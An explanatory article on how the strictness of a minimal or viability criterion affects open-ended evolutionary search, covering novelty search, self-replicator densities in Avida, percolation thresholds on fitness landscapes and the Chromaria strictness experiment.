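# How strict a viability criterion can be before open-ended search stalls

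## What a viability criterion does and how open-ended search can stall

Open-ended search is computer search with no final target. An ordinary search program looks for the best answer to a stated problem and stops when it finds one. Researchers build open-ended programs to keep producing new kinds of things for as long as they run, such as bodies for simulated animals, strategies in a game, or pieces of software. They model these programs on biological evolution, which has been diversifying life for about 3.8 billion years. The idea comes from artificial life, the field that studies lifelike processes in software. Machine-learning researchers have since taken it up as a possible route to AI systems that keep making discoveries.

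Some of these programs make altered copies of a candidate only if it passes a fixed test. The literature usually calls this test a minimal criterion. "Viability criterion" is a plainer name for the same thing, since the test determines which lineages survive. The search can't begin if no candidate can pass, and the test has no effect if every candidate passes. Anyone hoping to use the test to keep out dangerous candidates would want to make it very hard to pass.

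### Searching for novelty

An evolutionary algorithm usually keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores each one's progress towards a goal with a fitness function, copies the high scorers with small random changes, and repeats. But reaching a hard goal often requires moving away from it for a while. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a Chinese finger trap, where you have to push your fingers together before you can pull them out. Researchers call such an intermediate point a stepping stone because it is valuable for what can be reached from it. Selecting candidates by their closeness to the goal tends to discard stepping stones.

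The alternative is novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, had first put forward. It ignores the goal and rewards a candidate for behaving unlike earlier ones. The experimenter chooses a way to describe behaviour in numbers, so that each candidate becomes a point in a behaviour space. A robot in a maze might become the coordinates of the spot where it ends up. The program also keeps an archive of past candidates that were highly novel when they appeared. The novelty of a new candidate $x$ is then its sparseness, the mean distance to its $k$ nearest neighbours in the archive and the current population:

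$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the $i$-th nearest neighbour, $\mathrm{dist}$ is a measure of difference suited to the task, and the experimenter chooses $k$ by trial and error. With $k = 3$ and neighbours at distances 2, 3 and 7, the score is 4. High scorers reproduce, and any candidate scoring above a set threshold enters the archive permanently, which discourages the search from revisiting what it has already found. Lehman and Stanley illustrate this with a two-legged robot. At first, falling over in a new way earns a reward. Once the search has used up the easy ways of falling, the only novelty left is to stay upright briefly, and eventually to walk.

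What counts as new depends on the behaviour space. If the space records only where a robot stops, two robots with quite different neural networks that stop at the same spot occupy the same point. Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2016) sort novelty into variation, innovation and emergence, so a run may produce plenty of variation but little innovation or emergence. Whether a search has stalled therefore depends partly on which kind of novelty one counts.

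Novelty search can also fail when too little limits what a robot can do. Its inventors expected it to work because a robot's body and the physics of its task restrict the possible behaviors. Without such limits, there are endless behaviors that are new but worthless. *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros, Cheney and Stanley, 2016) gives the example of robots that can wander outside the maze, where the search keeps finding new but useless behaviors. In 2010, Lehman and Stanley proposed minimal criteria novelty search, which counts a candidate's novelty only if the candidate shows some basic competence, such as staying inside the maze.

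### The test for reproduction

In *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution through the Artificial Life World of Chromaria*, Soros and Stanley (2014) treat reproduction on Earth as the natural example of a viability criterion. An organism has offspring only if it develops and maintains working reproductive machinery. This test is hard, since even a single cell that copies itself is complicated, but it doesn't rank organisms. A mayfly and an elephant both pass without having to beat each other on a common scale. In software, the program can do the copying, so candidates don't need reproductive machinery and the designer can choose another test. In Chromaria, a creature must find a place whose colours match its own to reproduce.

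The same work proposes four conditions that any process, on Earth or in a computer, must meet if it is to be open-ended:

1. Individuals must meet a nontrivial minimal criterion before they can reproduce.
2. The evolution of new individuals must create new opportunities for meeting that criterion.
3. Individuals must themselves decide how and where they interact with the world.
4. The potential size and complexity of individuals must have no ceiling in principle.

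The condition about new opportunities explains how a fixed test can coexist with endless change. Giraffes could not have evolved before there were trees. The requirement to reproduce stayed the same, but earlier organisms created new ways to meet it. A human designer could not list such a sequence of opportunities in advance, so Soros and Stanley want the individuals to find them for themselves.

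If only candidates that pass the criterion may reproduce, as the first condition requires, the search needs a seed, meaning at least one passing candidate at the start. Most evolutionary algorithms begin with a random population, which may contain nothing that passes a nontrivial test, and in that case the run ends. Soros and Stanley call finding the seed a challenge in its own right. They also say that too trivial a criterion gives uninteresting results and too demanding a criterion restricts the search too much, but they give no figure for either limit.

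Soros and Stanley present the four conditions as a hypothesis and leave open whether they are sufficient. Four years later, Soros (2018), in *Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, still described the field as lacking "an empirically validated theory" of what open-ended evolution needs. Taylor (2015), in *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems*, offers a rival list of five requirements and claims that together they are sufficient: individuals that reproduce robustly, a medium that allows a practically unlimited diversity of them, the capacity to produce offspring more complex than their parents, mutational pathways from one viable individual to others, and a continuing drive for change. The pathways matter most for the question of strictness. An individual may in theory be capable of having more complex descendants but still be stuck because every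 small change to it is fatal. Soros and Stanley make a similar point when they observe that evolution can follow a path only while each step passes the test.

### Telling whether a search is still open-ended

To say that a search has stalled, one needs an account of what it was doing before. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, offer a formal one. An observer watches a system produce a sequence of artifacts. Having seen the first $t$ of them, the observer predicts a later artifact, number $T$, and $\ell(t,T)$ measures how wrong the prediction is. The system is novel if

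$$\forall t,\ \forall T > t,\ \exists T' > T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

In words: whatever the observer has seen so far, and whichever future artifact one picks, a still later one is harder to predict. The system is learnable if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t < t' < T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

which means that a longer history always improves the prediction. A system is open-ended, for that observer, if and only if it is both. A television showing random static fails, because once the observer has learned the statistics of the static nothing further will be surprising. A television that someone keeps switching to arbitrary new channels fails as well: each channel is a surprise, but earlier channels are no help in predicting the next.

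Real searches run for a limited time, so Hughes and colleagues also allow a system to be finitely open-ended, up to some time horizon. They add that novelty and learnability "give no guarantee of coverage," so a search can be open-ended while leaving whole regions of the space unvisited. A strict criterion can therefore close off part of the space without ending the search, as long as the rest still holds surprises.

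Learnability has been described as a generalisation of the minimal criterion, but the two are only loosely alike. A viability criterion is applied to each candidate before it reproduces, whereas learnability is a property of a whole sequence as seen by an outside observer. A run could test every candidate severely and still produce only near-copies.

*Safety* researchers have found the definition convenient. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adopts it while acknowledging that different observers will judge novelty differently. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that an agent can go on producing novel and learnable behaviour without getting better at anything. They propose to track useful information instead. Their "bit-equivalent" of a reward level $\rho$ is the least information about the environment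 that an agent needs in order to choose actions with expected reward of at least $\rho$:

$$B_\rho = \inf_{A:\ \mathbb{E}[\bar r_\theta(A)] \ge \rho} I(\theta; A)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the unknown facts about the environment, $A$ for the chosen action, $\bar r_\theta(A)$ for its mean reward, and $I$ for mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. An environment is open-ended if some agent can make the average bit-equivalent of its rewards grow in proportion to time.

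They work only with bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly picks an action and receives a reward, and they don't consider viability criteria. Still, two of their proofs suggest limits on open-ended search. With a finite set of actions, the bit-equivalent can never exceed the logarithm of the number of actions. By analogy, if only $N$ candidates could ever pass a test, the useful information would be capped at $\log N$, however long the search ran. Even with infinitely many actions, the average bit-equivalent grows at most logarithmically with time if the actions' mean rewards are independent draws from one distribution, so that trying one action reveals nothing about the next. A criterion that let through infinitely many candidates with nothing in common might therefore be almost as bad as one that let through only a handful.

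### What "strict" can mean

Soros and colleagues define strictness as how hard the criterion is to satisfy. But it may be hard to satisfy for a candidate assembled at random, or for an altered copy of a candidate that has already passed, or it may be hard to show that a candidate passes. A criterion can be very hard in one of these senses and easy in another.

Suppose a program searches strings of 100 binary digits by flipping one digit at a time, and a string passes the test if its first 20 digits are all ones. The random pass rate, the share of randomly generated candidates that pass, is $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million. The offspring pass rate, the share of altered copies of passing candidates that also pass, is 80%, because a copy fails only if the flipped digit is among the first 20. From one passing string, the search can reach all $2^{80}$ passing strings without ever failing the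 test. Now suppose a string passes if it contains an even number of ones. Half of all random strings pass, so a starting string is easy to find, but the search cannot move from it because every altered copy fails. If the program flips two digits at a time instead, every copy passes, so the offspring pass rate depends on how the program makes its changes as well as on the test.

A living population descends from candidates that passed the criterion, so its success rate may differ greatly from the rate for random candidates. This is why, as Soros and colleagues write, a criterion "can be very strict even as many still succeed in satisfying it." Taylor's mutational pathways concern the altered offspring. Even a high pass rate among these offspring doesn't prove that the pathways are good, because those that pass may all be trivial variants of their parents.

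It is easy to check whether a binary string passes its test, but other tests are easy to pass and very hard to check. Suppose a program must never delete a certain file, whatever input it receives. Most random programs would pass because they do very little, and so would most altered copies of a harmless program. But it is very hard to show that a complicated program will never delete the file on any possible input. If the gate admits only candidates with strong evidence that they are harmless on every input, it is strict even when nearly all candidates are harmless.

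A safety-grade criterion is strict because it requires strong evidence that a candidate will almost never cause a specified harm. Its false-accept rate is the probability that it passes an unsafe candidate, and its true-accept rate is the probability that it passes a safe and useful one. For a given method of checking, a higher standard of proof lowers the false-accept rate and usually lowers the true-accept rate too.

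This may get worse as a search goes on. Hughes and colleagues describe open-ended systems as "increasingly unpredictable by design," and expect informed oversight to become harder as the artifacts grow more complex. Under their definition, an inspector who stopped learning today would always go on to meet candidates harder to predict than any seen so far. Because the candidates are learnable, the inspector could avoid this, but only by learning as fast as the search moves. Hughes and colleagues regard directing such a system effectively while keeping it open-ended as an open problem.

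### Four ways to stall

A search stalls when it stops producing new kinds of viable candidates, even if it still produces other candidates. This can happen for quite different reasons.

The simplest way for a search to stall is to never find a first viable candidate. This happens when random candidates pass the criterion too rarely for the number of tries available and nobody has supplied a viable one as a seed. Supplying a seed removes the need for luck, but it also fixes the starting point, which Soros and Stanley expect to influence which paths evolution explores.

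A search that starts from a seed can stall near it. Nearly every altered copy may fail the criterion, the copies that pass may all lie in one small region, or no new ways of passing may ever appear. Taylor writes of evolution getting stuck in dead ends. Such a run can look healthy because the population is full of candidates that pass.

When a viability criterion is too loose, degenerate candidates that do nothing interesting pass it, multiply and take over. The stated purpose of a nontrivial criterion is to prevent this, and making the criterion stricter fixes the problem.

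Finally, the criterion may reject nearly all the useful candidates that mutation reaches because nobody can show to the required standard that they are safe. The few that pass will probably resemble candidates that someone has already checked, so the surviving population will look much like one whose mutations never get far from the seed. Telling the two cases apart requires examining the rejected candidates. A looser criterion would let the search move again but would admit more harm, whereas better methods of checking might restart the search without admitting more harm.

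A designer who relies on the viability criterion for safety has to raise its standard of proof, which may also make passing candidates rarer and more scattered. How far can each kind of strictness go before the search stalls, and can a test keep out serious harm without reaching that point?

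## Calculations of how rare and how connected viable designs can be

A search without a seed has to find its first viable candidate by luck. Suppose a share $p$ of random candidates passes the criterion, and the program draws its candidates independently of one another. The first success then takes $1/p$ tries on average. All of $n$ tries fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one success is

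$$P = 1-(1-p)^n \approx 1-e^{-np}$$

The approximation holds when $p$ is small. Almost everything depends on $np$, the number of successes to expect from the whole budget.

If one in ten thousand candidates passes, a program that can try 500,000 candidates can expect 50 successes and is nearly certain to find at least one. If one in a million passes, the chance of finding at least one falls to about 39%, and at one in 100 million it is about 0.5%. When each candidate passes with probability $p$, the average wait for a success is $1/p$ tries, but a budget of that size succeeds only 63% of the time, and a 95% chance takes about $3/p$ tries. These calculations leave out the work of checking each candidate, which can require a great many tests for a safety-grade criterion.

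### How rare self-copying programs are

Christoph Adami's group at Michigan State University has measured $p$ for one natural criterion, whether a program can copy itself. The group uses Avida, a software world in which small programs reproduce with occasional errors and compete for memory and processor time. An Avida program is a string of instructions drawn from a set of 26. For very short programs, the group could try every possible string.

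C G, LaBar and colleagues (2017), in *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm*, ran all 209 billion programs of eight instructions and found 914 that reproduce, or about one in 228 million. They found none among the programs of seven instructions. A random sample of 500,000 eight-instruction programs would therefore contain a self-replicator about 0.2% of the time. C G and Adami (2021), in *Information-theoretic characterization of the complete genotype-phenotype map of a complex pre-biotic world*, tested all 5.43 trillion programs of nine instructions. There are too many longer programs to test them all, so Adami and LaBar (2015), in *From Entropy to Information*, sampled them at random.

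| Instructions in program | Programs tried | Self-replicators found | Per billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | all 11.9 million | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | all 309 million | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | all 8 billion | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | all 209 billion | 914 | 4.4 |
| 9 | all 5.43 trillion | 36,171 | 6.7 |
| 15 | 1 billion at random | 58 | 58 |
| 30 | 1 billion at random | 106 | 106 |
| 100 | 300 million at random | 17 | 57 |

These figures depend on what counts as viable. Adami and LaBar found many programs that divided once into two programs that could not divide again. They counted a program only if its offspring could also reproduce, so a looser test would have given higher densities.

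Longer programs do better at first because they have more places to put the working part. Adami and LaBar explain this with the word "origins". Only one seven-letter string spells it, but 52 eight-letter strings contain it, since the spare letter can go at either end and can be any of 26. The total number of strings has grown only 26-fold, so the density has doubled. The apparent fall at 100 instructions may occur because some instruction ruins replication wherever it appears, and longer programs are more likely to contain it. With one fatal instruction among the 26, about 31% of random 30-instruction programs would avoid it, but only 2% of 100-instruction programs would. Adami and LaBar say only that the trend may reverse, and 17 finds is a small sample. Still, any rule that bans something everywhere in a design is harder for random candidates to satisfy as they get longer, even if the rule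 never changes.

Guesses of $p$ based on a known design can be badly wrong. Avida comes with a hand-written self-replicator of 15 instructions. If it were the only self-replicator of that length, a thousand processors each testing a million programs a second would need about 50,000 years to find it. At the density that Adami and LaBar measured, the same processors would find 58 self-replicators every second.

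The density of viable designs also depends on how the program generates candidates. Adami and LaBar took the 58 self-replicators of length 15, measured how often each instruction occurred in them, and drew a billion new programs with those frequencies, of which 14,495 were self-replicators. With 500,000 candidates, the chance of finding at least one self-replicator rises from 3% to 99.9% under the same criterion. But the frequencies came from self-replicators they had already found, so a designer who hasn't found any viable designs couldn't use this method directly.

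The programming language also affects how rare viable designs are. Avida's designers had assumed that self-replicators were too rare to find at random. Some were later found that way, which LaBar, Adami and Hintze (2015), in *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*, attribute to a change in Avida's instruction set. If a single instruction meant "copy the whole program", self-replicators would be very common. The share of random candidates that pass therefore depends on the criterion, the language and how the candidates are generated.

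### When a lineage persists

Once a search has a viable candidate, the random pass rate matters much less than the offspring pass rate. Say each viable parent makes $k$ altered copies before the program removes it, and a share $q$ of those copies passes. Each parent then leaves $kq$ viable offspring on average, and one founder leaves an expected $(kq)^t$ viable descendants in generation $t$. If $kq$ is below one, this number shrinks towards zero and the lineage is certain to die out. At $kq = 0.9$, for example, it produces ten viable candidates on average, including the founder, and then ends. To persist, a lineage needs

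$$kq > 1$$

Even then it can die of bad luck while it is still small. Write $m$ for $kq$ and suppose the number of viable offspring varies at random around $m$ in the usual way for rare events (a Poisson distribution). The whole lineage dies out only if the line of every offspring dies out, which gives an equation for the probability of extinction $\delta$:

$$\delta = e^{m(\delta-1)}$$

At $m = 1.1$ the solution is 0.82, so a single founder fails 82% of the time, compared with 20% at $m = 2$. With twenty unrelated founders at $m = 1.1$, the chance that all of them fail is about 2%.

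Offspring pass rates can differ widely between candidates that meet the same criterion. A nine-instruction Avida program has 225 neighbours, which are programs that differ from it in exactly one instruction. C G and Adami found that the most robust self-replicator has 74 neighbours that also replicate, while the least robust has none. If each altered copy changes one instruction, the most robust program needs to make just over three to average one that replicates. The least robust program would never produce one, so a search that starts from it can stall immediately.

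The calculation should count only altered copies. Many evolutionary programs also keep the parent or allow exact copies, so a lineage can survive indefinitely without changing.

### When viable designs join up

A lineage that does change may still circulate forever among a few dozen viable designs. Two viable designs are linked if they differ by a single change. Without failing the test, the search can reach only designs in its seed's cluster, the set of designs connected to the seed by a chain of these links.

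Gavrilets and Gravner (1997), in *Percolation on the Fitness Hypercube and the Evolution of Reproductive Isolation*, worked out how large these clusters are when viability is purely random. In their model, each genotype has a large number of genes, $L$, each in one of two forms, and is viable with probability $p$, independently of all other genotypes. Population geneticists also call this the Russian roulette model, as in *Genetic drift promotes and recombination hinders speciation on holey fitness landscapes*. They used percolation theory, which studies when scattered open sites join into a path across a material.

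The reasoning is the lineage calculation over again. A viable genotype has $L$ neighbours, of which $pL$ are viable on average. Each viable neighbour has $L-1$ further neighbours of its own, and again about $pL$ of them are viable. When $L$ is large, these paths seldom run into one another early on, so the viable genotypes fan out like a family tree in which everyone has $pL$ children. If $pL$ is below one, every such tree dies out, and even the largest clusters contain only some multiple of $L$ genotypes. If $pL$ is above one, some of the trees keep growing until they merge into one giant cluster. Its size is of the order of $2^L/L$, and it comes close to every point in the space. For designs with $d$ single-step neighbours, the condition is

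$$p > \frac{1}{d}$$

For designs of length $L$ with an alphabet of $K$ symbols, $d$ is $(K-1)L$. In *Genetic Correlations Greatly Increase Mutational Robustness*, Greenbury, Schaper and colleagues (2016) trace the same criterion to the biologist John Maynard Smith, who argued in 1970 that proteins could evolve smoothly only if each working protein had at least one working neighbour.

The change at the threshold is abrupt. Suppose each design has 1,000 neighbours, and a viable design must pass every one of several independent tests. If a random half of all designs pass each test, nine tests leave 0.195% of designs viable, which is above the threshold of 0.1%, and ten leave 0.098%, just below it.

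| Tests | Share of designs that pass | Viable neighbours per design | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.391% | 3.9 | 98% of viable designs in one giant cluster |
| 9 | 0.195% | 1.95 | 78% in one giant cluster |
| 10 | 0.098% | 0.98 | no giant cluster; about 43 designs around a typical seed |
| 11 | 0.049% | 0.49 | no giant cluster; about 2 designs around a typical seed |

Once the tenth test is added, a search from a seed can reach a few dozen designs, whereas before it could probably have moved across the whole space. A designer who watched only the random pass rate would miss this change, because the rate halves as it did at each earlier test and a seed still turns up within about a thousand random tries.

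Even above the threshold, some viable designs remain cut off. In *Percolation on fitness landscapes*, Gravner, Pitman and Gavrilets explain that when viability is assigned at random, all viable genotypes join into one cluster only if more than half of all genotypes are viable. They consider so high a share biologically unrealistic.

A search may also be unable to cross a giant cluster. In the percolation argument, the search can try every neighbour. If each parent makes only ten altered copies and there are nine tests, a parent leaves 0.02 viable offspring on average, and the lineage dies out even inside a giant cluster. It would need more than 512 copies per parent to persist. Larger changes don't remove the problem. If the program may alter one or two of 1,000 binary digits at a time, each design has 500,500 neighbours and the threshold for a giant cluster drops to about two in a million,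 but a search near that threshold needs around half a million copies to find one viable step.

### When similar designs share a fate

The random-viability formula fails for Avida. An eight-instruction program has 200 neighbours, so the formula puts the threshold at 0.5%, but the measured density of self-replicators is more than a million times lower. If the 914 self-replicators were scattered at random, almost certainly all of them would be isolated. C G and colleagues found only 20 isolated ones. The rest form 21 clusters, and almost three quarters of all the self-replicators belong to four of these. At nine instructions, the largest cluster contains 27,753 programs, which is 77% of all the self-replicators, or 91% if programs that are rotations of one another count once.

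Self-replicators cluster because a small change to a working design often leaves the working part intact. About one in 228 million eight-instruction strings is a self-replicator. That is about as rare as a string with 5.9 of its instructions fixed, since $26^{5.9}$ is roughly 228 million, so on average about two of the eight instructions are free to vary.

Models of molecules show the same pattern. Greenbury and colleagues compared computer models of RNA folding, protein folding and protein assembly with random maps in which each shape had the same number of sequences, but assigned at random. Mutated sequences kept their shape far more often in the biological models than in the random maps, by several orders of magnitude for the rarer shapes. In the biological models, sequences with the same shape also formed large connected networks at frequencies several orders of magnitude below the threshold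 for such networks in random maps.

Viable designs can also be cut off from each other when their parts depend on one another. In RNA, a C-G pair cannot become a G-C pair through single changes without breaking the bond on the way. According to Greenbury and colleagues, a stem of $n$ such bonds splits the sequences for one shape into about $2^n$ separate networks, so four bonds give about sixteen. Avida's eight-instruction self-replicators use two different copying mechanisms, and no chain of viable single substitutions leads from one type to the other.

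Gravner and colleagues built a model in which both effects appear. They link neighbouring genotypes at random and require linked genotypes to pass or fail together. With an average of half a link per genotype, a giant viable cluster needs only half the usual share of viable genotypes. As the average approaches one link, the required share falls towards zero relative to the usual share, because a viable block of linked genotypes has more neighbours than a single genotype and so more chances to touch another viable block. Past one link, the required share rises again, and at two links it is almost three times the usual share. By then one enormous block takes up much of the space, and it almost certainly fails, which removes most of the routes. The threshold curve rests on a heuristic argument, which the researchers checked with simulations of 10 to 20 genes.

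Another of their models uses a list of random rules, each forbidding one combination of settings at two positions. A design is viable if it breaks no rule. When designs are long, some design is almost always viable if there are fewer rules than positions, and almost always none is if there are more. The average number of viable designs can be misleading here. With 1,000 positions and 2,000 rules, the average over all possible lists is more than $10^{50}$, yet under a typical list no design is viable. A tiny fraction of lists, with unusually many viable designs, accounts for the whole average.

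Before that collapse, the viable designs stay well connected. With 500 rules for 1,000 positions, fewer than one design in $10^{30}$ passes, so random search would never find a seed. But a simple algorithm can construct a passing design directly from the rules, and the viable designs form a single cluster about nine times in ten. This criterion would therefore be quite workable for a search that started from a seed.

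When each rule involves three positions, no known method finds a passing design quickly in every case. Calculations with tools from statistical physics suggest that the viable designs split into separate clusters before they disappear. In these calculations, a single cluster gives way to exponentially many at about four rules per position. A proof shows that by 4.51 rules per position, almost certainly no viable design is left. If the calculations are right, adding rules would first trap a search near its seed and only later leave no viable design to use as a seed.

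### Pathways in a real system

For open-ended evolution, Taylor requires more than a connected set of viable designs. Mutational pathways must also often lead to individuals that are at least about as fit as their parents, so that a population has "room to move". A population can't move along a chain of viable designs if selection keeps pushing it back to where it started. A program that applies only a viability criterion doesn't have this problem, but many programs also rank the candidates that pass.

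Taylor also notes that the pathways change, because organisms alter the conditions in which others live. A neighbouring design that was unviable may become viable, or the reverse. Soros and Stanley rely on this when they require new individuals to create new ways of meeting the criterion. Every calculation above fixes the set of viable designs in advance, so it could predict a stall when the search would have made new designs viable and continued. C G and colleagues suggest that letting programs grow longer may also open paths that are closed to short ones, and Taylor cites a proposal that loosely coupled, redundant parts let evolution get round dead ends.

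Applying the formulas to a working system also requires numbers that are hard to get. Each extra instruction multiplies the number of possible Avida programs by 26, which rules out exhaustive counts for programs much longer than nine instructions. Sampling may give only an upper bound. If 500,000 sampled candidates all fail, we can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about six in a million pass, but the true figure might be one in a million or zero. A collection of designs already known to work doesn't provide the density either. Adami and C G (2021), in *Emergence of functional information from multivariate correlations*, point out that biologists know tens of thousands of variants of one HIV enzyme but cannot use them to calculate the density of working sequences, because the variants weren't drawn at random from all possible sequences.

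The number of neighbours is just as problematic. It has a clear value when a program changes one symbol at a time. If the program can rewrite any part of a candidate in one step, every design is a neighbour of every other, and the percolation threshold is no longer useful. The offspring pass rate is still useful, but researchers have to measure it, and it may change as the search reaches new kinds of designs.

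Greenbury and colleagues found that neighbouring sequences with the same shape tend to reach similar sets of other shapes by mutation. The correlations that keep mutated copies viable therefore also slow the discovery of new shapes, although large connected networks give a population more starting points for finding them.

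## Experiments that vary strictness directly

Testing how strictness affects a search that creates its own opportunities requires running the same search several times and changing only the criterion. Soros and colleagues did this in 2016 with Chromaria, an artificial world that Soros and Stanley had introduced two years earlier. In Chromaria, strictness is how closely a creature's colours must match the ground where it settles.

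### The world and its queue of parents

Chromaria is a flat white area with a colourful border, and its creatures are shapes made of coloured pixels. Each creature has two small evolved networks. One draws the body, and the other generates the larger neural network that steers it. The steering network receives a compass reading and the colours from a 10-by-10 grid of sensors at the front of the body, half of them under the creature and half ahead of it. Its four outputs turn the creature left or right, set its speed and determine when it stops to "plant" itself.

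A creature gets one attempt at planting. The program compares the creature's colours with those of the ground under its sensors. If they are similar enough, the creature freezes where it is and the program makes an altered copy of it. If the attempt fails, or the creature never makes one, the program removes it without offspring. Each copy starts on top of its parent and has to move away before planting, because attempts in the first 25 time steps don't count.

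Planted bodies become part of the ground, so a creature with a new colour creates a place where others of that colour can plant. To test how much this matters, Soros and Stanley (2014) stopped creatures in half of their runs from sensing one another's bodies, so that only the original border and background counted as ground. The threshold was the same in every run. All the normal runs spread out and diversified over 50,000 reproductions, and none of the restricted ones did. The spread of the creatures' paths, measured as the variance of their positions, was 1,579 in the normal condition and 625 in the restricted one with one seed, and 1,273 and 380 with another. At the same strictness, a search can therefore continue or stall depending on whether creatures that meet the criterion create new ways for others to meet it.

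The program keeps successful planters in a queue of at most 100 parents. The parent at the front reproduces and goes to the back. An offspring that plants joins at the end, and the oldest parent drops out if the queue is full. The program doesn't rank the parents. Because a parent leaves only when a newer success displaces it, a run can't die out the way a lineage can in the branching calculation, however rarely the offspring pass. If the criterion were too strict, the seed would keep producing offspring that fail, and the run would not get away from the seed.

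### What the thresholds require

To compare colours, the program sorts every pixel into one of eight bins: black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, cyan or magenta. Let $b_i$ be the share of the body's pixels in bin $i$ and $g_i$ the share of the ground's. The program adds up the differences:

$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{8} |b_i - g_i|$$

Soros and colleagues describe the threshold, $\tau$, in two opposite ways. In their main text, planting succeeds if the matching value is above $\tau$. In the caption to their diagram of the test, the matching value is the summed difference, and planting succeeds if it is below $\tau$. The original description by Soros and Stanley settles the matter. They allowed colours to differ by at most 12.5%, which they equate with a $D$ of less than 1 out of 8. A threshold of 87.5% therefore means 87.5% alike, and a creature passes if

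$$D < 8(1-\tau)$$

A higher threshold is stricter, as the results also suggest.

But $D$ can never get near 8. The shares for the body add up to one, and so do the shares for the ground, so $D$ is at most 2, which happens when they have no colour in common. The proportion of their colouring that they share is $1 - D/2$. If the program follows the published description, the percentages make the settings look much closer together than they are:

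| Criterion | Threshold | $D$ must be below | Colouring that body and ground must share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 95% | 0.4 | more than 80% |
| Moderate | 87.5% | 1 | more than 50% |
| Forgiving | 75% | 2 | any at all |

A creature that is half magenta and half blue has a $D$ of 0.8 on ground that is 70% magenta, 10% blue and 20% white, so it passes the moderate criterion and fails the strict one. On ground that is 90% white and 10% blue, its $D$ is 1.8, and it still passes the forgiving criterion. A threshold of 70% would not test colour at all.

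### Fifty runs from one seed

Soros and colleagues carried out 50 runs. Each run lasted 350,000 reproductions and took five to seven days. They used the moderate threshold for 20 runs, the strict one for ten and the forgiving one for ten. In the other ten, they removed the criterion, so every creature had an offspring whatever it did. All 50 runs started from the same seed, a two-coloured creature that could plant on the border.

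The researchers measured divergence by the colours of the creatures' bodies. They divided the possible red, green and blue levels into a cube of 216 bins, six along each side. Every 250 reproductions, the program assigned each parent in the queue to its bin and counted the disjoint components, which are groups of filled bins that don't touch one another. If the parents came in three neighbouring shades of blue and one distant green, the count would be two. Because this count covers only one moment, the researchers also counted every bin that a run filled at any time, to measure how far the population travelled.

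They warn that a count of one component is ambiguous, since the population could have converged on a few colours or scattered so widely that it fills the whole cube. But this experiment has at most 100 parents and 216 bins, so the population can't fill the cube at any one moment. By a rough calculation, 100 colours picked at random would form about a dozen components, if bins count as touching when they share a face. A count close to one in this experiment therefore points to convergence.

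| Criterion | Runs | Mean disjoint components | Mean bins filled over a run, out of 216 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (95%) | 10 | 1.34 | 51 |
| Moderate (87.5%) | 20 | 2.24 | 178.5 |
| Forgiving (75%) | 10 | 8.59 | 216 |
| None | 10 | 12.16 | 216 |

The strict runs hardly left the seed's magenta and blue, and their worlds changed only slightly over hundreds of thousands of reproductions. Populations in the moderate runs were almost as uniform at any one moment, but their colours shifted over time, and they covered more than three times as many colours over a whole run. The forgiving runs reached every colour bin and maintained several unrelated groups of colours at once. With no criterion, the component count was about the same as for random colours.

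The creatures' behaviour also varied with the strictness of the criterion. Under the strict criterion, some turned left at an edge between magenta and blue and planted when they reached a patch of white. Under the moderate criterion, more complicated bodies made the ground harder to read, and many creatures ignored colour and steered by compass. Behaviour was most varied under the loosest criterion.

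The researchers compared neighbouring settings with a t-test at each sampling point and found a significant difference in component counts at 97% or more of the points. Successive samples come from the same runs, so these thousands of tests are not independent. The strict and moderate settings differ much more clearly in the number of bins filled. Moderate runs filled 127 more bins on average than strict runs, about seven times the standard deviation among those moderate runs.

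### More planting without more variety

Planting success rose steadily under all three criteria, roughly doubling by the end of the runs. The search therefore had enough candidates that could pass the strict criterion. Offspring inherited the colours and steering that had worked for their parents.

Soros and colleagues attribute the rising success to gradually improving behaviour. The spread of suitable ground may explain part of the rise. Each success leaves a patch of matching colour, and the next offspring starts beside it. In a world filled with magenta, blue and white, a near-copy of the seed has plenty of places to plant, while an offspring with a new colour has very few.

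Anyone who watched only the pass rate would have thought that the strict runs were thriving.

### Why the runs with no criterion stagnated

When every creature reproduces, selection can't remove mutations that damage steering or planting. Success rates in the ten runs with no criterion fell from the start and ended at zero. By then no creature in the breeding population tried to plant, although the program would have allowed any attempt. Crashing into walls became common. Only creatures that try to plant leave a body behind, so the world stopped changing once the attempts ended.

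These same runs have the highest component count and filled every colour bin. Body colours could keep varying after useful behaviour had disappeared, so the colour measures can't detect this kind of stall. The evidence for the stall comes from the planting rates and the pictures of the worlds.

Soros and colleagues conclude that open-ended evolution needs a minimal criterion. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, that a criterion preserves the ability it tests for. In Chromaria, only planting changes the ground, so a population under no pressure to plant will probably stop changing it eventually. If creatures could alter their world in other ways, change might continue without the criterion.

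The control also removed several requirements at once, since creatures no longer had to match the ground, wait 25 time steps or ask to plant. The forgiving criterion barely tests colour, so its runs probably differed from the control mainly because creatures still had to move away and plant. Adding runs at a threshold of 70% would separate the effect of this requirement from that of the colour test. If those runs stayed active, requiring creatures to move away and plant would be enough to avoid degeneration without a colour test.

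### Limits of the result

The experiment tested only three non-zero levels, so it can't show whether exploration falls off gradually or suddenly. The drop from 178.5 bins to 51 occurs somewhere between requiring creatures to share half of the ground's colouring and requiring them to share four fifths. Percolation theory predicts an abrupt change when viability is purely random, but looking for one here would require testing many more thresholds in that interval. The researchers also didn't report pass rates for randomly generated creatures, so it is unknown how rare a passing creature was at each setting.

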